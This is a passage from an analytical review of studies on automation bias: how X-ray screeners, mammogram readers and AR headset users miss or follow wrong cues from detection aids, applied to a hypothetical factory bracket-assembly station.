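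Half of the knives in the miscue group shared an image with a wrong mark, compared with a quarter in the mixed group. If each group's loss was about eight points and all of it came from those images, miscues lowered knife detection there by about 16 points in the miscue group and 32 points in the mixed group. Such a difference might arise because, unlike at a real checkpoint, a wrong mark in the miscue group always meant that the bag held a gun or a knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in this group learned to keep searching whenever they judged a mark to be wrong. The mixed group is more realistic because wrong marks also fell on harmless bags. The loss may also have spread to knives in images without marks, but the group averages can't show this.

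Like the students in the prescribing study, screeners may have stopped searching after dealing with the false alarm. Response times were similar in all three groups, so there is no sign that screeners rushed, but they may have spent more of the time on the mark and less on the rest of the bag. Eye-tracking could test this, and Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used it in 2012 with a simpler task, in which people searched for a letter T among letter Ls. According to Huegli and colleagues, people looked mainly at the marked areas. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, add that people missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. That comparison shows that marks help when they are right, but not that people would have found the unmarked targets without the aid.

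The results for bombs are more reassuring. Huegli and colleagues say that screeners found most of the 16 bombs the detector missed. The averages in the table imply that they found at least about 60% of these bombs in the mixed group, 68% in the miscue group and 72% in the false-alarm group. These minimums assume that screeners found all 48 marked bombs, so the true shares are higher if they missed any. But all three groups had the detector, so the experiment can't show whether screeners without it would have found more of the 16 unmarked bombs.

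### Targets with no mark

An earlier experiment did include a group without the detector. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, analysed the results of 98 screeners who looked for weapons hidden inside laptops and other electrical devices. Two groups, one with the detector and one without, saw the devices in separate trays. A third group had the detector but saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector marked 12 of 16 bombs.

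Screeners missed the four unmarked bombs in trays 60% of the time and those in bags 82% of the time. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger conclude that screeners relied too much on the detector. That may be right, but screeners also rejected the detector's correct alarms for 42% of the marked bombs in trays and 54% of those in bags, so these bombs were very hard to recognise even when marked. A fair test of reliance would compare how often the two tray groups found the same four unmarked bombs.

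The results for guns and knives are closer to the bracket worker's problem, because the detector didn't cover those items, just as the camera doesn't cover loose screws. The detector never marked an image that contained a gun or knife, and it had no effect on how many the screeners found. This is evidence against the prediction that people become worse at finding whatever an aid leaves out. But this was probably a favourable case, because the screeners were professionals who could tell from the device's name that it detects explosives, and they found most of the guns and knives fairly easily.

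Together, the two airport experiments suggest that a detector's failure to mark knives did little harm, while a wrong mark elsewhere in the image did some. Results from breast screening are nearly the opposite. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 professional readers examined 60 cases with the output of marking software. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of those. The readers did so badly that the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. The table shows how often each group correctly referred a woman with cancer for further tests.

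| Where the software put its marks | Cancers | Correct with software | Correct without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Nowhere | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software did less than half as well on the unmarked cancers as readers without it, a relative drop close to the one in the prescribing study. The drop was smaller when the software had marked the wrong place.

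Some of the difference may come from the readers, because the team added the second group later and could not assign people at random. Readers with the software also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, although not significantly so in statistical terms. They sent fewer healthy women for tests too, so they may just have been more reluctant to refer anyone. If that reluctance explains nine points of the drop in each category, the software's failures account for about 16 points on the unmarked cancers and four on those with marks elsewhere. Under this crude correction, missing marks still have a larger effect than misplaced ones.

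Experienced readers who re-examined the images judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on them. Excluding these six, readers with the software correctly judged 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. For cancers where the software had marked only other areas of the image, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences were still statistically significant.

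The readers also had good reason to trust the software more than they should have. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The experiment shows what can happen when a familiar aid gets worse without its users noticing. A factory could create the same situation by moving a detector to a new product whose parts it recognises less well.

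Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the absence of marks. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully. They may also have seen something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The software was designed only to help people find abnormalities, not to judge them. But in earlier tests it placed an average of about two marks per case, most of them false, so an image without marks stood out and may have seemed especially safe.

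Average results can hide such losses. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists read old mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at the original screening. Marking software raised the share of correct readings of these cancers from 32.2% to 42.1%, although it marked only 16 of the 31. It also raised the share of healthy cases they wanted to follow up, from 16.9% to 23.9%. These totals don't show whether the radiologists got better or worse at finding the unmarked cancers.

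### Distraction or an early end to the search

Kunar and colleagues compared wrong marks with missing ones under more controlled conditions. They trained people with no medical background to find cancers that the team had inserted into real mammograms. In one pair of experiments, people looked for a single known cancer, and in another they looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses. The table shows how often people missed a cancer when only 2% of the images contained a target, the same rate as one loose screw per 50 brackets in the earlier example.

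| Display | One known cancer | Cancers among a range of masses |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Mark on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Mark elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Aid running, but no mark | 25.8% | 16.3% |

With one known cancer, a missing mark did more harm than a wrong one. The aid marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and gave no mark for 20. People with the aid missed about 11.5% of the 100 cancers on average, which was no better overall than people without it.

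Response times suggest that people stopped searching early when the aid gave no mark. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to reject a healthy image, compared with 0.93 seconds for people without an aid. The average rose to 0.75 seconds when the aid wrongly marked a healthy image, perhaps because the mark kept people looking a little longer. The comparison with unaided people is less certain because they took part in a separate experiment with fewer images and so had less practice.

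The order was reversed for the range of masses, where a wrong mark did more harm than no mark. When the aid marked nothing, people even missed fewer cancers than people with no aid did. This doesn't mean that they searched better, because saying "yes" more often also reduces misses. They reported a mass in 32% of the healthy images without marks, while unaided people did so in 13% of healthy images.

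The reversal may have occurred because the two tasks produced different kinds of miss. The single cancer was easy to recognise once a person looked at it, so most misses probably came from not looking. The varied masses were harder to judge, and a mark elsewhere could influence the judgement as well as the search. Kunar and colleagues found that people were also more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the marked area. If so, a missing mark would be the main danger for a loose screw, which is obvious to anyone who tests it, while a wrong mark might matter more for a part that looks almost right.

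Rarity made a large difference in the simpler task. When half of the images contained the known cancer, people missed only 1.7% of unmarked cancers and 2.5% of those with a mark elsewhere. A trial that adds many faults to make them easier to count could therefore fail to show most of the problem. Bombs, guns and knives appeared in 24% of the images in the 2025 airport experiment, far more than at a real checkpoint, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real work. Rarity also affects experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) that specialists missed a much larger share of cancers in their ordinary clinical work than when they searched for the same cancers in a test session.

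*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how people searched X-ray images. The 45 participants, all novices, saw each image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. They then used the mouse to move a small window that revealed one part at a time. In half of the trials, an aid judged the whole image and framed it in green with the words "no threat" or in red with a warning. The aid never showed where the threat was.

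With the aid, people uncovered less of the harmless bags before they answered. Since the aid gave most of those bags a green frame, this is fairly direct evidence that a "no problem found" message shortens a search. The shorter search was not clearly harmful here, because people found about 90% of the threats with or without the aid and lost accuracy mainly by reporting threats in harmless bags. However, the aid missed only two threats per person, too few to measure how often people found those threats themselves.

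Participants had either five or ten seconds for each image. Those with five seconds found about nine percentage points fewer threats and searched less of the harmless bags. Rieger and colleagues had expected the shorter limit to change how much people depended on the aid, but they found no sign of this. The aid also reduced the search of harmless bags, but its effect was not noticeably larger under the shorter limit. A faster factory line could therefore make workers check less even if their trust in the overlay stayed the same.

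People may also search less because they expect help later. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched a medical image before seeing the software's marks. In that first search, they covered less of the image than people who had no software. In Kunar's own experiments, however, novices missed fewer cancers overall when they always searched a mammogram before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials.

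### Marks compared with general alerts

A detector can warn of a problem without marking its location. The bracket overlay, for example, could replace the red ring with a banner warning of a problem with the step. Researchers call a mark on one place a direct cue and an alert about the whole image an indirect cue. An indirect cue can't draw the worker's attention to the wrong hole, but the worker then has to search all four.

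*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared two aids for luggage screening. One drew a green circle around the suspected item, and the other drew a green border around the whole image. People made better use of the circle, and greater reliability clearly improved performance only for people who had the circle. After the aid was taken away, people who had used one did better than people who had never had one, and the benefit was greatest for users of the more reliable circle. Their eye movements showed that they had spent longer looking at the targets, so they may have learned to recognise them. This finding counts against the idea that working with an aid must weaken a person's own ability to find things.

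Direct cues hurt detection when they are wrong. Goh also ran a 2005 experiment with Douglas Wiegmann and Poornima Madhavan, in which students searched greyscale X-rays for knives. As Huegli and colleagues summarise it, the students benefited from correct marks but missed most of the knives when the mark was somewhere else. Wrong marks hurt the students' detection much more than the professional screeners'. The screeners' colour images may have made the knives easier to see, and their training probably helped too.

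Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, also found an advantage for marks. Sixty people looked for knives in images of bags shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. They had no aid, a mark showing a location, or advice to "stop" or "pass" the bag. When the aids were right 90% of the time, both helped people tell bags with knives from bags without, and the mark helped more. At 60% reliability, neither helped. Liechty suggests that a mark lets people check the aid's judgement within a small area, while advice about the whole bag gives them nothing specific to check.

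A verdict without a location can be hard to use well even when it is usually right. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) gave people a text verdict that was 93% reliable and compared their performance with several models of how a person might combine the verdict with their own judgment. Performance came closest to the least efficient model, in which people defer to the aid instead of weighing both.

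These comparisons cover what people do when the aid gives an alarm. When the detector finds nothing, a mark and a general alert look much the same, because neither shows the worker where to look. Replacing the red ring with a banner could reduce distraction at the bracket station, but it wouldn't give the worker a new reason to test a screw when no warning appears.

An aid's reliability may affect how people respond when it marks nothing. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested 18 graduate students with a simulated aid for subway security that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In interviews, students with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every image it called safe, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice. Each group had only six students, and what they said about their checking may not match what they did.

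Zhou also tried a mode that hid every image the aid classified as safe, so students checked only the rest. At 90% reliability, the aid would be expected to classify about three in every 30 forbidden items as safe, and students could not catch these because they never saw the images. Students with the 90% aid still gave this mode the highest average trust ratings of the three modes they tried, although most of the differences were not statistically significant in such a small group.

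## What happens when AR guidance is wrong or silent?

AR guidance can fail a worker in three ways. A wrong cue points to the wrong object or gives a wrong instruction, as when the overlay shows the bracket worker an instruction to use a screw that is too short. With a missing cue, the aid leaves a real target or error unmarked, such as a loose screw. An event outside the guidance is unrelated to the guided task, such as a warning light that comes on beside the bench.

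Workers can make commission errors when a cue is wrong and omission errors when a cue is missing. In Skitka's second experiment, training reduced only commission errors, so evidence about one type of error is a poor guide to the other. Most AR experiments have tested wrong cues.

### Arrows that point to the wrong object

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 psychology students to find one object among 48 spread around a room. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks, and many looked alike. The students wore a HoloLens 2 headset, studied a picture of the target for five seconds, and then searched with or without a cue. The cue was an arrow that always pointed towards the target, a small map with the target's position marked, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

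The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other 28, the cues were wrong in two of the 12 searches with each cue (17%). In those searches, a look-alike replaced the target in the room, and the arrow and the map led to the look-alike. The students should have selected a plain blue block, which meant "not present". These students were warned in the instructions that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, but they weren't told after a search whether they had been right.

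| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong | Average over all 12 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% | 74% |
| None | – | – | 65% |

The averages for the two cues are weighted for ten right cues and two wrong ones. A wrong map did about as badly as a wrong arrow. One sentence in the published paper gives 57%, not 43%, as the share of wrong-cue searches in which students with the picture chose the blue block. The 43% is probably right, because the paper later puts the error rate with the picture at about 60%.

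This is strong evidence that people follow wrong cues. It doesn't show whether they notice errors that have no cue, because the arrow always pointed at something. The comparison with unaided students is also rough, because their 65% comes mostly from searches in which the target was in the room, and finding an object is a different task from concluding that it is absent.

Warden and colleagues argue that the most helpful cue did the most harm when it was wrong, but the comparison between the arrow and the picture is not quite fair. When the target was missing, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the true target. Students who chose the look-alike with the picture in view had mistaken it for the target without being directed to it. The 30-point gap between the two cues therefore combines the effect of being pointed at the wrong object with the effect of having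 no picture to check it against.

A simple model of search explains why checking mattered so much. Without a cue, the average search time is

search time = a + nT/2,

where n is the number of objects, T is the time it takes to reject one of them, and a is the time it takes to confirm and select the target. The division by two reflects the fact that people find the target after looking at half of the objects, on average. A perfect arrow reduces the time to a + T, because it leaves only one object to inspect. With 48 objects and Warden and colleagues' estimate of 0.4 seconds per object, nT/2 comes to 9.6 seconds, close to the 10 seconds that the arrow saved.

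A person following the arrow doesn't have to search for the object but still has to confirm that it is the right one, and only at that stage can they catch the arrow's mistake. Students with the arrow had to compare the object with a picture they remembered, while those with the picture cue could compare the two directly. This is a reason to show the worker at the bracket station what the right screw looks like as well as where it goes.

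Students who correctly overrode a wrong arrow also took longer, averaging 41 seconds compared with 11 for those who accepted the look-alike. Part of the difference comes from the task, since confirming that an object is missing requires checking the others. But a worker who doubts an overlay faces a similar choice between accepting the cue at once and starting the search again.

Students did better with the arrow than with no cue, even though two in 12 cues were wrong. If they responded the same way at other accuracy levels, the arrow would beat no cue when it was right more than about 68% of the time, and beat the picture when it was right more than about 77% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because people might check an arrow more carefully if it were wrong more often. But the pattern resembles the one in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

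### Wrong cues in later headset experiments

The 2023 experiment used errors planned by the researchers. In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) instead used a real object detector, YOLOv5, to produce the headset's cues. They gave 53 people cues that were accurate either 100% or 88.9% of the time, and compared both groups with searches without cues. Cueing could speed up the search and improve performance, but people with imperfect cues did much worse than those with perfect ones, and wrong cues often misled them.

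This study is closer to the bracket station than earlier wrong-cue research because its cues came from the kind of software a factory might use. It still doesn't show what happens when the guidance is silent, because the wrong cues gave people something to follow.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, provides a fairer comparison with unaided people. In its second experiment, 33 students wearing a HoloLens 2 searched a wide virtual scene of 18 objects with various arrows, lines, highlights and maps. In half of the trials, one cue in six was wrong. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the real target was always in the scene, so a student who ignored a wrong cue could still find it.

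Students made errors on 51% of searches with a wrong cue, 25% of searches with no cue and 3% of searches with a correct cue. A wrong cue roughly doubled the error rate compared with no cue, which is good evidence that following it does harm. The harm was smaller than in the 2023 experiment, when students made errors on 87% of searches with a wrong arrow. Having a real target to find may have made it easier to reject the cue, although the two experiments also used different objects and scenes.

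The dissertation did not replicate the earlier finding that the best cue does the most harm when it fails. The most effective single cue was a line from the student's view to the target. When the line was wrong, students' error rate was not significantly higher than when a less precise arrow or a map was wrong. Each student saw only one wrong example of each cue, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. When Warden pooled this experiment with one on a desktop screen and one in virtual reality, wrong pairs of cues did slightly more harm than wrong single cues.

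A factory should therefore expect workers to follow some wrong overlays, whatever form the graphics take. More precise or realistic overlays may make workers follow wrong guidance more often, but this is less certain.

### Targets that the headset leaves unmarked

Warden and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), in which soldiers searched for targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. The cue appeared either in a headset or on a hand-held display. The headset cue helped more than the hand-held one when it was right, but did more harm when it marked the wrong object. It also made the soldiers less likely to detect other high-priority threats that had no cue.

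Researchers use the term "attentional tunnelling" for concentrating on one part of a scene for so long that other important things go unnoticed. This is a plausible danger in assembly, because a worker who looks from one highlighted hole to the next may look less at everything between them.

Warden's dissertation tested the idea again and found only weak signs of it. In all three experiments, students searched for an ordinary target, which sometimes had a cue. Occasionally the scene also contained a high-priority target, which never had a cue but which students were told took precedence. On the desktop screen, they missed 48% of the priority targets when the ordinary target had a cue and 43% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

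The miss rate was higher in the headset experiment, at about 64%, but again cueing the ordinary target made no significant difference. When all three experiments were pooled, there was still a trend towards more misses with a cue, but it was not significant (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more.

Although the result is negative, that interval makes an effect as large as those in the cockpit experiment and the prescribing study look unlikely in Warden's task. Misses rose by 38 percentage points in the first and by 29 points in the second.

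One possible reason is that the cues never marked priority targets, so students had no reason to expect help with them. The cockpit monitor, in contrast, usually announced the kinds of events it missed. Airport screeners' situation was more like that of Warden's students, and they found about as many guns and knives with an explosives detector as without one.

The AR guidance also never warns workers about loose screws at the bracket station, so they might keep testing the screws. But Warden's cues only showed people where one target was, while workers can take a green mark to mean that the whole step is correct.

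Tunnelling may still occur, for two reasons. In the desktop experiment, the line that led directly to the ordinary target raised misses of the priority target by about 11 points compared with no cue, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The headset experiment also had little unaided data for comparison, because each student had only two searches in which a priority target appeared and the headset gave no cue.

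The headset's narrow field of view may have added to the misses. The scene was virtual, so students had to turn their heads to see anything outside the 43-degree-wide display. An assembly worker can see a real workpiece beyond the display's edges, so the overall miss rate of 64% shouldn't be applied to factories.

### A warning light beside the work

Whether a person notices an event outside the guidance depends on how much attention they have left. Warden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of head-up displays in aircraft, which project information onto the pilot's forward view. When the graphics lined up with the world outside, pilots did better with the information on the display but were worse at detecting events that it did not show.

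*Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction* (Chaudhari, 2025) tested something similar during physical assembly. The 100 participants worked in construction trades such as plumbing and electrical installation. Their main task was to fit missing pipes and conduits to a full-scale panel, following either paper drawings or a 3D model that a HoloLens 2 overlaid on the panel. The model came in two levels of detail.

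The cover story was that the finished unit would use natural gas. A flashing red light on the panel meant a gas leak, and participants had to turn the light off immediately using the switch beside it. A researcher turned the light on 90 seconds into the task.

| Instructions | Never noticed the light | Noticed it but did not turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Paper drawings | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Headset, less detailed model | 9.5% | 9.5% |
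| Headset, more detailed model | 8.6% | 17.1% |

Only six people never noticed the light, one with paper and five with a headset. Others noticed it but then ignored or forgot it. In total, the light stayed on for about 14% of the people with paper, 19% of those with the less detailed model and 26% of those with the more detailed one. These differences are suggestive, but the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance.

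People with paper also turned off the light soonest, and those with the more detailed model took longest. These response times may understate the headsets' effect because they leave out people who never turned off the light, who made up a larger share of the headset groups. Chaudhari concludes that headsets impair hazard detection, especially when they display more information, and reports a larger impairment among older workers.

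None of the participants had used an AR headset before or had any training with it beyond calibration, so some of the delay could come from unfamiliarity with the device. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the graphics from the effect of wearing the headset, because nobody wore a headset with the graphics turned off.

The same research programme, which included students as well as industry workers, found that the more detailed AR model made assembly faster and reduced errors and rework. So headsets could improve the guided task while making people slower to notice something beside it. This is a real example of the split between total errors and unflagged errors, but it differs in an important way because the gas warning flashed and was not a fault in the work, unlike a loose screw. The experiment is reasonable evidence that headset users have less attention to spare, but it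 doesn't measure how often they would find a fault they had to look for.

### Wrong instructions beside a correct manual

Visual search takes seconds and ends with a single choice, but *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, studied wrong guidance in a longer, hands-on procedure. At a research centre in Graz, eighteen people used a laboratory rig to mix coloured water, following instructions in a HoloLens 2 headset. They could ask an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what to do next, or consult a manual that was always correct.

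In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 substeps. Nobody warned the participants. The mistakes were plausible, but participants could catch them by looking carefully at the rig or by comparing the assistant's answer with the manual, which opened at the relevant page next to the assistant's chat window. The assistant made no mistakes in the second and third tasks.

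Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. Five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three. In total, they followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. The share of people who followed the wrong instruction fell from 44% for the first to 33% for the last. Rejc counted a wrong instruction as followed even if the person had checked the manual first, but not if the person corrected the mistake before acting.

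The 39% rate for the assistant's wrong cues is lower than in the search experiments. Participants in Graz had more time and could see a correct answer, either of which might explain the difference. But 39% is still high when the correct instruction is on the adjacent display.

The thesis compares participants who followed at least one wrong instruction with those who followed none. Participants rated their trust in the AI out of five.

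| Measure | Followed at least one (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the tasks | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust after the first task | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Time looking at the manual, first task | 333 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Time looking at the chat window, first task | 365 seconds | 291 seconds |
| Substeps correct, first task | 69% | 94% |
| Substeps correct, second task | 89% | 96% |
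| Substeps correct, third task | 77% | 88% |

Rejc found that people with higher trust followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). This trust rating came after the first task, when people who had caught the assistant's mistakes had good reason to lower it. They had started with similar trust to people who missed the mistakes, so the correlation may mainly reflect people losing trust after catching a mistake, rather than too much trust causing people to follow wrong instructions.

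The gap in performance needs the same caution. People who followed wrong instructions got an average of 4.9 substeps wrong in the first task, compared with 0.9 for the others. But they followed only 1.9 wrong instructions on average, so if each of those spoiled one substep, they made about three other errors, perhaps because an early mistake affected later steps. They also did somewhat worse in the next two tasks, when the assistant was always right. Some of them may have found the procedure harder and so been less able to recognise a bad instruction.

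The eye-tracking results are the most useful for measuring how much people check. Across the three tasks, people with higher trust spent less time looking at the manual and more at the chat window. Both correlations were modest, at about 0.3. They appear to treat each person's three tasks as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Time spent looking at the manual did not predict who would follow a wrong instruction. The correlation was close to zero, and those who followed one had spent slightly longer on the manual, on average. Long looks could mean confusion as well as careful checking. People can also read the right page without noticing the discrepancy, as in the "looking but not seeing" experiments. Time spent on the two windows also excludes time spent examining the work itself, which is the most important check at the bracket station.

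The assistant's errors lowered trust, which did not recover during the two error-free tasks. After the first task, trust averaged 2.63, compared with 3.51 among 18 people in an earlier experiment who used the same assistant without the planted errors. The earlier group's trust was already 0.40 points higher before they started, so the errors probably account for only about half of the gap.

A short paper from the same study, *An Investigation of Trust and Overreliance on Conversational Instructions in Augmented Reality*, was accepted for the CUI 2026 conference on conversational interfaces. It covers the same 18 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

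The third task was a little closer to testing a missing cue. When participants began, some parts were already on the rig but arranged differently from the starting point in the instructions, and participants had to notice and correct the mismatch. They completed fewer substeps correctly than in the second task, but the score combines this problem with all the others, so it doesn't show how often they caught the mismatch.

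### Trust in AR instructions

People may be less inclined to question instructions that appear on the work itself. Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025), in *From Following to Understanding*, asked 16 novices to make pour-over coffee and build a simple electronic circuit while wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. The instructions were correct, and the headset did not sense what people did. For one of the two tasks, short reflective prompts also appeared below some steps, asking whether the step was necessary, how it affected the outcome, or what would happen if something changed.

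In interviews, all 16 people said they were generally sceptical of what chatbots told them, but they did not express the same scepticism about the AR instructions. Their trust in the instructions averaged 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee task and 4.5 for the circuit task. Two of them said, "I never doubted it before I failed the task." Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions seemed to be part of the physical task, and that people had little reason to question them because the display was simple and named no source.

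That is worrying for the bracket station, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The AR instructions came from ordinary human-made guides and differed from the chatbot's, so participants may have been judging who wrote the instructions rather than how they were displayed. The instructions they trusted were also correct, so their trust was justified.

Rejc's earlier experiment is a partial test, because all 36 people wore a headset. Half had the AI assistant as well as the manual, and half had only the manual. With correct guidance, the two groups' trust after the first task was almost identical, at 3.51 and 3.49. Although the questions differed, both ratings were much lower than in Zhang and colleagues' study, so a headset doesn't guarantee near-total trust.

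Chaudhari's dissertation gives some evidence that AR makes AI guidance more convincing. Construction workers trusted design information about equally whether they believed it came from a person or an AI system, except that errors in safety-critical information reduced their trust in the AI. AR made them less sceptical of information from AI, which might help when the information is right but would make a wrong overlay harder to catch.

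The reflective prompts did make people think more about the task. People who saw them scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on a later quiz, and opened 54% of the available explanations on the steps with prompts, compared with 32% on the same steps without prompts. Most said the prompts had not distracted them. Thirteen of the 16 said that clear instructions without prompts often led them to carry out steps automatically.

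The headset did not sense the work, so task success gives a little evidence about errors without warnings. The reported success rates were 94.8% with prompts and 68.8% without, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it doesn't show whether the prompts helped people avoid mistakes or find them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately give wrong cues or leave any out.

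Unlike the "Verify" reminder in Skitka's second experiment, a prompt about a step can appear even when a detector has found nothing wrong, so the bracket worker would still get a question such as "How could you tell if this screw were loose?" We don't know whether the question would lead the worker to test the screw. In the circuit task, prompts also lowered people's ratings of their own understanding from 4 to 3 out of 5, which could be a benefit if they had been overconfident.

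### When workers ask whether a step is right

People using fixed AR instructions sometimes stop to question their work. Ye and colleagues observed this in a study of six people before they built RegulAR, the assistant whose detection results appear earlier. Participants made a mug cake or set up equipment for a hybrid meeting while a headset showed fixed instructions and an AI model could answer questions about the camera view. The researchers built likely failures into the tasks.

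The participants often paused because they wanted to know whether what they had done was right and whether they could move on, but seldom because they had forgotten the next step. Ye and colleagues took this as a reason to build an assistant that offers these judgements without being asked.

The same observation suggests a risk of automation bias. These people had questions about their work because the fixed instructions included no feedback on it. With a green mark, they would have had an answer before they asked, even if the mark covered only part of the step. Six people are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not measure whether they stopped checking once they had an answer.

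None of these experiments measured how often people catch real assembly errors that a working detector fails to flag. Slawomir Tadeja, a manufacturing researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has given a talk on AR in assembly. According to the abstract, AR reduced errors and saved time in complex assembly compared with touchscreens, while more traditional methods were better for simple tasks. The talk also covers how users' biases affect their use of AR with camera-based error detection, but the abstract doesn't specify those biases, give figures for them, or show whether workers miss more unflagged errors.

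## Where does the older evidence fail to transfer to AR instructions?

Predictions about the bracket worker rest mostly on experiments with people who watched gauges, wrote prescriptions or searched X-ray images. Some differences between their situations and the worker's should make the worker less likely than a student in a cockpit experiment to overlook an unflagged error, and others should make the worker more likely to overlook one.

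### Checking one's own work

The bracket worker fits the screws and then checks them, whereas Skitka's students watched for events they had not caused and the airport screeners judged bags that somebody else had packed. The prescribing students' task is the most similar to the bracket worker's, because they wrote the orders they were supposed to check.

Doing the work themselves should lower workers' risk for some errors, because they know what they meant to do and can notice when the result is different. Palmer's *Procedural Error Monitoring and Smart Checklists* argues that people usually detect their own errors, and that displays should help by making the consequences immediately obvious. A loose screw has no obvious consequence at the station, so the worker has little to alert them to the error.

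For other errors, the belief that caused the mistake also keeps the worker from checking properly. Suppose someone interrupts the worker after the third screw, and the worker returns thinking that all four are tight. They have no reason to test the fourth, and a green mark would match what they already believe. The cockpit students had no such belief about a gauge.

Airline crews also check their own routine work. Most airlines have pilots carry out normal procedures from memory and then confirm the key steps with a checklist (Boorman, 2001). Observers on 60 flights recorded 899 departures from procedure, 194 of them in the use of checklists, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article. In 48 of those 194, crews did not carry out the act-then-check routine correctly (Berman and Dismukes, 2010). On one flight, the first officer forgot to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode,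 perhaps out of habit from a more common version of the aircraft, and the pilots then did not notice.

Professionals' checks of their own work can lapse even when the airline requires them. These counts don't show how often crews caught their own errors, and the crews weren't compared with crews who had no checklist. But if workers already catch few of their own errors without a detector, there is less checking for guidance to reduce.

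A green mark appears after the worker has acted, so the worker has had a chance to form a view first, which should reduce reliance on the mark. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, find that people rely more on an AI system when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. But making a judgement first doesn't make people ignore the aid. Rosbach and colleagues found that the network's figure had almost as much influence on the pathology experts' second estimates as the experts' own earlier estimates did. Giving good advice about half the weight is generally sensible, so this isn't in itself a sign of bias.

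The worker's role probably lowers the risk for errors they can notice as they make them, but has little effect on the risk for errors that come from a false belief. None of the AR trials above tested this by comparing people who checked their own work with people who checked a colleague's.

### Instructions that hide a judgement

A worker who sees a red ring knows the software has judged something to be wrong, and can look at the hole and disagree. A new instruction may depend on a similar judgement without showing it. Kyaw and colleagues designed their headset system to treat some departures from the plan as creative choices and adapt later instructions to them. If a factory's overlay changed its instructions without notifying the worker, the worker could follow a plausible next step without learning that the software had found something unexpected in the last one.

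Evidence from aviation suggests that instructions are riskier than descriptions when the aid is wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

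An overlay that shows the next action is closer to a command display, which should raise the risk. But the evidence is only moderately relevant, because the displays studied gave wrong information, whereas the bracket overlay fails to flag a loose screw. Warden's later headset experiments also found no clear sign that the most effective cue did the most harm when it failed.

Hiding the detector's judgement could even lower the risk, because a worker who thinks the sequence is fixed won't read the next instruction as approval of the last step. The risk is probably highest for a worker who knows that the software checks something but not what it checks.

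An overlay can suggest that a step is correct by showing no warning, displaying a completion mark or moving automatically to the next step. Researchers should test these separately because each could affect workers' checking differently.

Büttner, Prilla and Röcker built a projection system with a "silent mode" (*Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, 2020). This mode displays no assembly instructions and only notifies the worker of errors. The absence of a message is the only sign that a step is right, so the worker has nothing to look at and no particular moment to respond. The cockpit experiment's results for unannounced events apply most directly to a display like this.

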